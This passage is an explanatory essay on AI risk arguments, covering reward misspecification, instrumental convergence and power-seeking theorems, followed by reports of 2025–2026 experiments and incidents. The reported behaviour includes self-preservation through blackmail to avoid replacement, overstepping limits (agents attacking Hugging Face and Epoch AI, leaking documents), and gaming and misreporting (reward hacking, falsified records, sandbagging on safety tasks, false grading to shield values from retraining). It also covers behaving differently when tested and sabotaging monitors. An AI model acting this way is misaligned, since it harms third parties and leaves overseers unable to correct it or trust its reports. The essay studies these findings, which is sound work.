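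The first of these reassurances is less convincing now. Developers train language models to act as agents and reward them for finishing tasks, so a model may well know that its words have effects. The user still gives instructions in English, but a numerical reward has helped to shape how the model responds to them. The problem of misspecified rewards can therefore return during training, and Marklund and colleagues mention recent reports of coding agents that modified the tests they were supposed to pass. A model could do this even if it could explain perfectly why it is cheating.

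### Knowing a limit and keeping to it

GPT-4o's answers show that it understood what was wrong with giving people tumours. The answers are weaker evidence of what a system would do if it had the means and a strong incentive. Russell's superintelligence would also understand that nobody wants a tumour. Better understanding rules out a disaster caused by misreading the request, but a machine that reads the request correctly could still cause one if the unstated limit has too little influence on what it does.

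In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith still thinks that understanding makes safe motives more likely, because a concept the model learns early can shape its motives later. Thorstad's evidence therefore has some weight, but tests in which a system could gain by crossing a limit it understands would be stronger evidence.

A system that cares about a limit also has to give it the right weight. If an AI cares only a little about honesty, it may lie once the stakes are high enough. If it cares about nothing else, it may become so obsessed with avoiding anything that could count as a lie that it is useless. Carlsmith thinks absolute prohibitions are probably a bad idea for this reason.

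He would still rather rely on limits to what an AI may do than on perfect long-term goals, because he thinks limits can tolerate more error. Suppose an AI cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some odd cases. Two honest people, Bob and Sally, would also disagree about some odd cases, but Sally's friends do not conclude from this that Bob is likely to deceive them whenever something unusual happens.

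This is partly because a limit works as a filter. An honest person rules out dishonest actions and chooses among the rest on other grounds, rather than searching for the most honest action available. Carlsmith adds to his comparison with cat-recognising software that a slightly wrong idea of a cat is good enough to recognise cats in most photographs, but a search for the most cat-like image possible optimises directly for that idea and is more likely to find where it is wrong.

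The comparison is less reassuring when the agent also has a goal that conflicts with the filter. The harder the agent searches for actions that serve this goal and pass the filter, the more likely it is to find one that passes by mistake. How much error in the filter is tolerable therefore depends on how capable the agent is and what other options people have left it.

There are arguments that slightly wrong long-term goals would lead to catastrophic power-seeking, but Carlsmith says he has not seen a comparable argument that slightly wrong limits probably would. Anyone who makes such an argument will also have to explain why current systems follow instructions as well as they do in situations their training did not cover.

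## Whether most goals lead to seeking power

Russell's cancer researcher harms people because that is the quickest way to do its job. The fourth premise of the argument concerns a less direct danger, that an agent might try to take power from people whatever its final goal, because power helps with almost any project. If this is true, a harmless-sounding goal offers little protection.

### Drives and reasons

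In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives" to protect themselves, keep their goals, improve themselves and gather resources. By a drive he meant a tendency "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom disliked the word because it suggests an urge that willpower may or may not hold back. In his 2012 version, he claimed that certain instrumental goals would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, which would give different agents the same reason to pursue them. He inferred that many intelligent agents would probably do so.

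Suppose a machine's only final goal is to calculate as many decimal places of pi as it can. It can't calculate them if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay on. Changing its goal would also stop the calculation, so it would resist that too, as the paperclip maximiser does. More computers and electricity would let it calculate more digits, so it has a reason to acquire both. It has these reasons even if it feels no fear of death or greed. People matter to it because they might switch it off and because they use materials and energy that it could use.

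Bostrom qualified this claim in several ways. Software can copy itself, so an AI might care little about the survival of any one machine and much more about the survival of its goal. Extra intelligence is also not always worth the resources it uses. A sea squirt larva, for example, swims about until it finds a suitable rock, then fixes itself there for good and digests part of its brain. An agent with equally strong rivals might lose more than it gained by expanding, or find that others had already taken everything within reach.

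The reasons also depend on circumstances. The pi machine might cooperate with people for years because that produced the most digits, then turn on them as soon as it expected to produce more digits without them.

Yudkowsky and Soares hold a stronger version of this claim. In *Instrumental Convergence*, another part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare instrumental goals to petrol, which nearly all drivers have to stop for, wherever they are going. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to want the resources of the stars for almost any set of goals it might have. "Almost any" is a claim about proportions, so testing it requires a way to count goals.

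### Shutdown or three other outcomes

An agent might have to choose between accepting shutdown, which leads to one outcome, and staying on, which lets it choose among three others, such as painting a fence, sorting a library or counting sand. We know nothing about its preferences, so each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite. The agent therefore has a one in four chance of preferring shutdown and a three in four chance of staying on to get another outcome. If staying on led to 999 outcomes instead of three, the chance of it accepting shutdown would be only one in a thousand.

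Turner, Smith and colleagues proved general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). They used a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward that depends on its state. The agent always takes the actions that maximize its rewards.

Their results do not depend on drawing rewards at random. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 9 for shutdown and 5, 4 and 1 for the other three outcomes, in which it stays on. It will choose shutdown. The same four numbers can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 9 in six of these arrangements, and in the other 18 the agent stays on. Whatever four numbers we start with, at least as many arrangements favour staying on as favour shutdown. This is what Turner and colleagues mean by "most" reward functions.

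The main theorem applies the same reasoning to much larger environments. If one group of long-run situations contains a relabelled copy of another group, most rewards favour ending up in the first. Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can never leave, while the rest of the environment offers many places to end up. So for most rewards, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward avoids shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player about to meet a ghost can die at once or turn away and reach thousands of other situations. Most rewards favour turning away, even though few of them resemble the game's usual score.

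Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by the best result an agent could get from a given state, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V\* is the highest total reward obtainable from state s. R(s) is the reward for being in s at the start, and the formula subtracts it because the agent has no control over it. E is the average over reward functions. The discount rate γ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the agent cares about the future. A reward one step away counts γ times as much as a reward now, a reward two steps away γ<sup>2</sup> times as much, and so on. The fraction at the front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

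In the shutdown example, let every reward be a random number between 0 and 1. Shutdown then has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. Being on has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three such numbers.

The discount rate also affects what the agent chooses. Suppose the agent spends one step simply being on before it reaches one of the three outcomes, and that this step has a random reward of its own. The probability that it stays on is then

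1/2 + γ/4.

An agent that cares about the distant future as much as the present stays on three times in four. With a discount rate γ of 1/2, it stays on five times in eight. An agent that looks only one step ahead is as likely to accept shutdown as to refuse it, because the three outcomes come too late for it to care about. The broad result about shutdown also applies only to agents that care fully about the long run. Turner and colleagues have other results that hold for every discount rate, but these require symmetries that few environments have.

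Even if power is defined as the ability to get what one might want, it doesn't follow that agents prefer it. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shows this with a small environment in which the agent can move north or north-east. North leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and north-east to one with a power of 2/3, yet north-east is the better move for two thirds of random goals. Moving to the state with more power can be a detour, much as going to a big international airport would be for most journeys, even though it offers more destinations than the local railway station.

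The theorems' limits matter more for the argument about danger. The theorems describe optimal agents in finite worlds that the agents can fully observe, whereas trained systems rarely act optimally and most real tasks are only partly observable. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they say they do not yet formally understand if, when or why agents that seek power in their sense tend to take it from others.

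### Which kinds of power agents would choose

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney seeks a more general result by dropping the assumption that an agent's goal is a sum of rewards collected over time. His agent moves through a decision tree, a branching diagram in which some forks are choices, others are decided by chance, and every path ends in a final outcome. From any point in the tree, the agent can choose among lotteries, which are sets of probabilities for the final outcomes. It has more power when it has a wider range of lotteries to choose from.

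The agent picks whichever lottery has the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the lottery's outcomes by the agent's own standards, weighted by probability. Tarsney assumes only what ignorance of those standards seems to justify, namely that no outcome is more likely than another to be valued highly, that no pattern of preferences is ruled out, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. He then examines four ways position A might offer a wider range than position B.

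| A gives more power than B if | A random agent picks A |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and at least one more | more often than B |
| B's lotteries all lie inside A's range, with room to spare in every direction | with probability 1 |
| the first condition would hold if some outcomes swapped labels | at least as often as B |
| the second condition would hold if some outcomes swapped labels | more often than B |

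Survival roughly fits the first row. A surviving agent could usually do nothing and get the same result as if it had been destroyed, so survival takes no options away. Free information also fits, since an agent can always ignore what it learns. Money, energy and computing power come closer to the second row because they help with almost anything. Where the second row applies, every agent with preferences would accept a small enough risk to gain the extra power.

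Tarsney admits that real choices rarely if ever fit the first two rows, because nearly every choice closes off something. He also proves that we could not use any ranking of all possible positions by power to predict which of any two a random agent is more likely to choose. His proof holds for three or more outcomes, and an example with four is enough to show why no such ranking works.

In one position, the agent can veto one of the four outcomes, and one of the other three is then chosen at random with equal probability. In the other, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, which leaves 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that likes every outcome but one prefers the veto, which guarantees it an outcome it likes, while the boost gives it only a 5/6 chance. An agent that likes just one outcome prefers the boost, which gives it a 1/2 chance of that outcome instead of 1/3. We therefore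 can't predict which position an agent will choose without knowing how many of the outcomes it likes.

This problem shrinks as the available power grows. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome for certain, so no other position would be better for any agent. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, and Tarsney concludes that it would tempt most agents of this kind unless they already had very good prospects or would have to sacrifice a great deal in the attempt. But if future AI agents live in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people fall far short of absolute power and seeking more power is risky, the theory may be of little use in predicting what they will do.

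The fourth premise therefore depends partly on the first. Instrumental convergence is a weak guide to how a system will behave when it is about as powerful as the people around it, but becomes more reliable if the system could overpower them.

Even then, an agent can gain power without taking it from anyone. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza are so meek that each would accept any topping another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza at the same time. Among agents that want different things and will not give way, one agent's power limits another's. The same paper leaves open exactly when this gives them a reason to disempower each other.

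### Worth having and worth pursuing

Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) that Bostrom moves too quickly from what would benefit an agent to what it would be rational for the agent to pursue. Gallow points out that a billion dollars would help him achieve his aims, but that he is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, a superintelligence that wanted only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would have no reason to stop and gather resources on the way, since that would delay the milk.

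Some defenders reply that gaining power would have only minor drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so the reply assumes something about what the machine wants, even though defenders say nobody knows this.

He tests the thesis with an imaginary superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. When Sia compares any two courses of action in a one-off decision, she is equally likely to prefer either. This is consistent with the shutdown example, where the agent has four complete plans: accept shutdown, or stay on and pursue one of three outcomes. The agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans, but three of the four begin with staying on.

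Gallow finds the same effect when Sia makes a series of decisions. Suppose she sees a different prize each day for ten days and must either take it, which ends the game, or wait. Nine of the ten plans that end with a prize begin with waiting, so she will probably wait on the first day. Sia is biased towards choices that allow more choices later.

Her second bias is towards keeping her present desires. Suppose that if she keeps them she can choose prize A or prize B, and that if she changes them she will choose A. There are then three possible futures: she changes her desires and gets A, keeps them and gets A, or keeps them and gets B. If each is equally likely to be her favourite, the chance that she keeps her desires is two in three. This supports one item on Bostrom's list, though *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that being rational about means does not require an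 agent to preserve its goals.

Finally, Sia tends to prefer acts that leave less to chance. A gamble mixes outcomes she likes with outcomes she dislikes, so its value is usually middling. A guaranteed outcome is more likely than a gamble to be either her favourite or the one she hates most. This bias can work against the first bias, because plans that keep many options open are often less predictable. Critics pressed Gallow about plans that begin by improving technology. He agreed that there are more of them but said he had no idea which bias would be stronger.

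None of this amounts to a bias towards staying alive. In another of Gallow's games, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. Each time she survives, she faces the same choice again. Most of her possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so a random Sia is much more likely to play roulette than to take the safe option. Wiping out humanity might also leave her with fewer choices, since agents tend to force decisions on one another. Gallow concludes that the thesis contains some truth but does not make catastrophe the default outcome.

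The roulette result is a good reason to distrust the counting method, but it is less reassuring about real machines. It assumes that how much Sia values one possible future is independent of how much she values any other, so knowing how much she would hate to die in the second round wouldn't help predict how much she would hate to die in the third. Real goals make these values related. The pi machine would dislike every future in which it died early, for the same reason each time, and would put the gun down. Likewise, an agent that wanted to be off would value many ways of being off about equally.

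### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad accepts that power is useful and asks what else the argument needs. He separates three claims:

1. **Goal realization.** Power would make an agent more likely to achieve its goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
2. **Goal pursuit.** A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
3. **Catastrophic goal pursuit.** They would be likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would lose control of its future permanently.

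Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, so the first claim is true of him. He also hopes to be paid every month, so the second is true as well. But he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. He might occasionally compromise on these values, but he would not abandon them for a large sum. Defenders of the argument have to show that AI agents will care so little about what happens to people that they would accept the end of human control to gain power.

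His distinction reveals a gap in many statements of instrumental convergence, including Bostrom's, which argue for the first claim and assume that the second follows. The example also shows that having many goals can protect others, but only if some of those goals count against harming them. A thief who wants a yacht, a vineyard and a racehorse has no less reason to rob a bank than one who wants only a yacht. The superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares describe might care about millions of things, and would be dangerous because human welfare was not among them.

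One of Thorstad's three criticisms of the theorem by Turner and colleagues is that it supports the wrong premise. The theorem suggests that an agent would resist shutdown, which would matter if the agent were already trying to disempower humanity, because people could not just switch it off. But an agent can avoid shutdown without trying to disempower humanity, since even an agent that wants to save the whales has a reason to stay on.

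In his second criticism, he imagines designers replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave, such as counting different numbers of sheep. If Dreamland has 100 states and staying in the outside world still leads to only three outcomes, a random agent's favourite is in Dreamland 100 times out of 103. By the logic of the theorem, most agents would choose to go there, and the danger would be easy to remove.

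Defenders will object that an intelligent agent would see through the trick, since one kind of sheep-counting is much like another. Thorstad sympathizes a good deal with this reply but says it abandons the method of counting states. If 100 dream states can be worth no more to an agent than one shutdown state, we can't predict what the agent will do from the number of states. I think he is right, and that counting arguments had the same weakness in the case of the network that learned to add.

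Third, he argues that we can learn little about any actual agent by shuffling its rewards. In his example, he can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but that does not show that he could easily have been one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options does not make him more likely to harm her either, although each addition increases the number of arrangements of values that favour a crime. Neither his upbringing nor a machine's training assigns values by shuffling them.

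### How the argument works for trained goals

The theorem is not needed to explain why a trained agent might try to stay on. Developers train agents to do things in the world, and most tasks remain undone if the agent stops halfway. As Russell puts it, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. This reason comes from the content of the goal, so it holds however many options Dreamland offers, since none of them would help the robot fetch the coffee.

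Training can also give an agent reasons not to seek power. Developers can reward it for accepting correction and penalise it for taking more access than it needs. Tarsney notes that an agent might dislike seeking power for its own sake, just as it might like it. If we knew nothing about the agent, we would have to treat the two as equally likely, and they would cancel out. With trained systems, we know that developers are trying to produce the dislike, but we do not know how well they have succeeded, or whether the dislike will hold when the agent has much more to gain than it did in training.

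The fourth premise therefore depends on which of two influences is stronger. The usefulness of power pushes an agent towards seeking it, while any concern the agent has for people, rules or correction pushes it away. Neither Bostrom's argument nor the theorems measure the influence of that concern.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, defend the premise for misaligned systems that are better than humans at virtually every cognitive task. They call the argument credible but say that establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence. They do not answer Gallow in detail because he deals mostly with one-off decisions, while dangerous behaviour would probably unfold over a series of decisions. They add that his brief discussion of such series does not fundamentally contradict the thesis. That is correct, but his roulette example comes from that discussion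 and deserves a reply.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do answer an objection from the philosopher Nate Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. Sharadin says that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some alternative. In their summary, he argues that gathering an extreme amount of power does not in general promote a goal better than gathering a moderate amount, that gathering extreme power also has costs, and that a specialised way of achieving the goal may work better than a general one.

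They reply that disempowering humanity would take little effort for a system far superior to it and would bring large benefits. A very capable agent could also seek power while using more direct methods. Drinking water may be the most important thing people do to stay alive, but they look after their health in other ways too.

How easy it would be to take control depends partly on whether the attempt could succeed. But Gallow's point applies here as well, since an agent that minded what it did to people might have a reason not to take control even if doing so needed little effort. The reply works best for agents that give human welfare no weight, and a misaligned system might give it some.

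Another objection is that an AI might have no overall goal to maximise. Training might leave it with a collection of habits that are each active in certain contexts and often compete, much as people act without thinking for most of the day. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that developers want systems that can plan, because planning is useful, and that a system that plans will notice when power would help. Habits could also be dangerous without planning, if training had strengthened them because they worked.

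They suggest that many people would plausibly take control of humanity if they could do so securely. Thorstad believes that most normal people find world domination rather unappealing. Neither offers evidence, which would be hard to get because almost no one has had the chance to do this. The history of tyrants shows that some people take as much power as they can, but tyrants are not a random sample of people.

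### Modest goals and short horizons

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider the difference between open-ended and closed-ended goals most important. "Maximise pleasure" is open-ended because it has no limit in time or space and more resources would always help, while "have fun tonight" is closed-ended because a few hours and some money are enough. They expect companies to build systems with open-ended goals because the incentives to do so are strong. They think that if companies did not, misaligned systems might be less likely to seek power in extreme ways than people often assume.

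A closed-ended goal is not completely safe. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can't be quite certain that there are 32 and that all meet the specification, so it might keep checking and gather resources for further checks. Each check is worth less than the last, but the agent will continue as long as nothing else has higher expected utility.

The example assumes that checking has no downside for the agent. Suppose instead that the agent starts with a 1 per cent doubt, that each check halves the remaining doubt, and that the agent considers each check as bad as a 0.01 per cent chance of failure. The sixth check removes about 0.016 percentage points of doubt, but a seventh would remove only about 0.008, so the agent stops after six. Even a slight dislike of wasted effort would keep it from turning the solar system into inspection equipment.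 Designers would still have to make sure that the agent had this dislike and that it considered the downsides for other people as well as for itself.

An agent with a short horizon also has less reason to seek power, as in the shutdown example. Gaining power usually means giving something up now for benefits later, and an agent that cares little about the future will often not make that trade. Bostrom likewise lists a very high discount rate among the reasons a superintelligence might choose not to develop a technology.

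He adds that discounting does not guarantee that an agent will eventually stop expanding. Suppose an agent is already sending out space probes that build copies of themselves. Discounting makes the resources that one more probe would bring in a hundred million years worth almost nothing today, but it does the same to the resources needed to launch it then. When the time comes, the comparison between resources used and resources gained will be much as it was for the first probe. A high discount rate is therefore more likely to keep an agent from starting to expand than to make it stop later.

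Short horizons also conflict with commercial demand for long-running agents. A company that needs a power station run for ten years has little use for a manager that cares only about the current week. It could use a succession of agents, each concerned only with its own shift, but each would then need some other reason to leave the station in good order for the next.

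## What current AI systems have done

Researchers can partly measure how far concern for people and rules restrains an AI agent. They put the agent in a situation where misconduct would help it reach a goal, and count how often it misbehaves. In July 2026 a large group of agents carried out a real attack, which gave researchers evidence from outside staged tests.

### The blackmail experiment

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) reports the best-known experiment. The researchers gave 16 leading models from several developers the job of handling email at a fictional company, and told them to serve American interests. The emails showed that the company was abandoning this aim, that an executive planned to replace the model that day with one that shared the company's new outlook, and that the executive was having an affair. Although nobody suggested blackmail, Claude Opus 4 threatened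 to expose the affair in 96 of 100 runs, and 12 of the 16 models blackmailed the executive in more than half of theirs.

The researchers then tested a version in which the new model had the same goals as the model it would replace but performed better, so the threat of replacement was the only pressure left.

| Model | Blackmail rate with replacement and conflicting goals | Blackmail rate with replacement only |
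|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0% |

GPT-4.1 seems to have been protecting the goal in its instructions, since it stopped blackmailing when its successor would pursue the same goal. Opus 4 still usually chose blackmail in that case. Anthropic could not tell how much of this came from a desire to survive, bad reasoning about the company's interests, or suspicion of the emails. No model blackmailed anyone when it faced neither a threat nor a conflict.

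Another version of the experiment is more directly relevant to instrumental convergence. The researchers gave Opus 4 one of eight goals, which formed four opposed pairs, and a chance to leak secret documents to a rival firm that shared its goal. It leaked them in some runs under every goal, from 84 per cent of runs when the goal was individual autonomy to 2 per cent when the goal was to put ethical principles first. Opposed goals led to the same misconduct, as the fourth premise predicts, but a goal with moral content almost stopped it, as Thorstad's bank robbery example would suggest.

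The main objection is that the scenario was contrived. The emails implied that honest persuasion had failed and that nobody could overrule the executive in time. The researchers also kept revising the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more often. Anthropic says the models generally preferred ethical methods when they were available, and that it knew of no such misbehaviour in real use. The data company Scale AI ran similar tests with notably different results. In Scale's *I'm Afraid I Can't Let You Do That*, Opus 4 recognised the early versions as tests, and the researchers had to make the clues subtler before it stopped saying so.

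However, suspecting a test seems to have made Opus 4 behave better. When Anthropic's researchers asked it to decide first whether the situation was real, it blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded that it was being tested. Telling it not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced blackmail in the main scenario only from 96 to 37 per cent. The experiment shows that the safety training of the time did not always prevent blackmail, even when the model wrote that blackmail was unethical. It doesn't measure how often an AI would blackmail someone in a real office.

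Anthropic later changed its training, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, this was because Anthropic had trained the model on invented scenarios similar to the test. The researchers got the same improvement from a dataset 1/28 the size, in which users faced ethical dilemmas and Claude gave advice. This is better evidence of a real change, because these examples were much less like the test and the model trained on them also did better on a broader assessment.

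Sonnet 4.5's clean record may also be partly due to the model recognising that it was being tested. NDTV's *AI Behaved Well Until Scientists Made It Think Nobody Was Watching* describes a July 2026 study in which Anthropic's researchers examined the model's internal activity as it read the blackmail scenario. They found patterns that represented ideas such as "fake" and "fictional". When they switched these patterns off, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Interfering with a model in this way may have other effects too, but the simplest explanation for the change is that the model became less able to recognise the test.

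### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, some of which were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to leave messages for each other. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

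The agents had little need to steal the answers, because within hours of making contact they had worked out how to produce them themselves. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. They hoped to find records of other test runs at Hugging Face that would show how the scorer worked, and METR concluded that this seemed to be their main motive. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check they were trying to get past.

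The agents realised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in anyway. In their written reasoning, they mentioned that the research on cheating would be useful and that they wanted to help their "peers". Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. About 7 per cent of the agents whose records METR examined had falsified parts of them on a small scale. When agents explained why they wanted to tamper with records, their aim was always to fool the scorer, and they never mentioned people. A commenter on the LessWrong discussion *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* wanted to honour one agent that had called the activity malicious and refused to take part.

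*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the investigators, calls the attack "a major warning shot". Pessimists see it as instrumental convergence in practice, since the agents gained access, pooled resources and tampered with records because all of this helped with a task. Sceptics can answer that OpenAI had set the agents to hack, that many had tasks with no honest solution, and that the main model involved was unusually persistent. Nothing METR reports suggests that the agents wanted to control anyone. This is only partly reassuring, because hundreds of agents knowingly did something they should not have just to get a passing score.

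METR's investigators had six days on site, left much of the reading to AI tools they describe as often unreliable, and could not question the main model. They also did not study how its training produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone to great lengths to publish harmful software on the real internet. The model kept writing that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases with minimal effects, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website and bypassing a restriction on data that required payment.

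### How often agents cheat

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published measurements of how often AI agents engaged in reward hacking across 25 scenarios. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the rate ranged from 0.8 per cent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. It was 4.1 per cent for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7. The seven models with the lowest rates were all from OpenAI or Anthropic.

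Such a large gap between models of the same period suggests that present methods do not inevitably produce frequent cheating. Gray Swan still thinks that the low rates are too high. It points out in its report, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, that agents meet such opportunities many times a day. An agent that met 100 a day and had an independent 0.8 per cent chance of cheating on each would cheat at least once on 55 per cent of days.

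The UK's AI Security Institute used an automated monitor to look for actions that broke the rules of its cybersecurity tests. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then took them. METR saw something similar in the Hugging Face attack, where agents broke a rule they knew.

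The low rates are harder to interpret if a model can tell when someone is measuring it. The LessWrong writer peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, took a task on which Fable 5.2 often cheated and added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent. The same sentence made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a few days and covered one task, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

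OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Astra could therefore cheat more often in ordinary work than in tests, although its score of 0.8 per cent isn't necessarily wrong.

### Tests that models passed

Google has tested whether its models would undermine the people who supervise them when given the chance. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in any of these tests, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* explains how Google designed such tests for earlier models. Researchers gave the model ordinary programming work in the company's real safety-research code that included a chance to weaken a safeguard,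 such as the monitor that reads the model's reasoning, which an aligned model would have no reason to do.

These tests are more realistic than the blackmail scenario, with no emergency or forced choice, and they test for behavior closer to what the argument predicts. A system that already wanted to escape human control would have a reason to disable its monitor whenever it could. Argon's restraint is therefore evidence against the idea that current models have a standing wish to escape human control.

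Argon's ability to spot tests weakens the evidence. Mowshowitz writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the model recognises tests much more often than earlier Gemini models did, and that the evidence is mixed on how much this affects its behaviour. In one case it decided against sabotage because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI". A model that refrains from sabotage only for fear of exposure may still commit it when it thinks no one is watching.

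Argon may also behave worse under pressure. The testing company Trajectory Labs asked agents for the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist and told them never to give up. As in the Hugging Face attack, the agents could not complete their task honestly. In October, about 40 of them tried to break into the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and some posed as its staff. According to Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?*, Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Argon, though Epoch AI has not verified this.

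Tests of other models for sabotage have had mixed results. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four leading models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). In later UK AISI tests, Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as Opus 4.6, but Opus 4.7 did not share this tendency.

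In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave models a stronger reason to interfere by assigning each one a research job to which, according to its own earlier messages, it had ethical objections. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the work secretly in 11 of 20 runs and openly in another eight. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. Ten other models never did, though many stopped or altered the work and told the team. A model that never interfered secretly in 20 runs could still have a true rate of secret interference as high as about 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

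An AI system can also harm safety research by doing poor work, without any clear plan to sabotage it. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra closely matched programming tasks, labelling some as safety research and others as work on AI capabilities. The model met about 10 per cent of the hidden requirements in the safety tasks and about 16 per cent in the capabilities tasks. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, finds this very alarming. He quotes Marcus Williams, who says there is no evidence of strategy and suggests that the model finds the safety tasks "sketchy" but does not want to refuse openly.

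### Models that grade other models

Another part of the work by Lynch and colleagues, an Anthropic study, had AI models read 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused, on ethical grounds, to help cause distress in other AI models or to help with mass surveillance. The models had to say whether Claude had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct answer was always no. The prompt added that developers would use any transcript that received a "no" to train future models not to behave in the same way. People sometimes describe the study as showing that AI models grade more leniently when they hear that the author will be punished, but its set-up was different.

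Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer in 85.6 per cent of cases. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that the wrong answer would discourage refusals, its error rate fell to 16.7 per cent, and that of Opus 4.8 fell from 74.4 to 3.3 per cent. Since the transcripts stayed the same, the stated consequence must have influenced the answers. One model reasoned explicitly that a truthful label would teach its successors not to refuse. When they could decline to answer, some Claude models still gave wrong answers in up to 26.7 per cent of cases.

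Models from other developers were wrong in only 1.1 to 14.4 per cent of cases. Lynch and colleagues warn against treating these figures as a ranking, because they chose transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend.

*Context Over Content* (2026) tested whether three AI judges, none of them Claude, changed their verdicts when the prompt mentioned that a model might face retraining or decommissioning. In 58 of 72 comparisons, the judges flagged no more unsafe answers than they did without that information, and often fewer. But they also became more lenient when the prompt mentioned deployment, which the researchers had expected to make them stricter. A wish to spare another model from punishment would not explain the leniency after mentions of deployment.

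Of all these results, the behaviour of the Claude judges is closest to what Bostrom predicted when he wrote that agents would protect their goals. The judges gave false answers to influence what later models would value. Many people share the value they protected, which was refusing to help with mass surveillance. But developers would find it harder to correct a model that protected a bad value in the same way, and they might not discover whether a model's value was good or bad until they tried to change it.

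### What the misconduct suggests about goals

Much of this behaviour looks like a narrow pursuit of scores. That would explain the cheating rates and most of the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents focused on a scorer with very little regard for whose computers they entered. If so, better scoring should remove much of the misconduct, and more capable systems should cheat mainly where they find gaps their developers missed, though they would find more of these gaps as they improved. A superintelligence that pursued only its score would still have alien goals, since it would give human welfare no weight, and it would have a reason to take control of whatever assigned the score.

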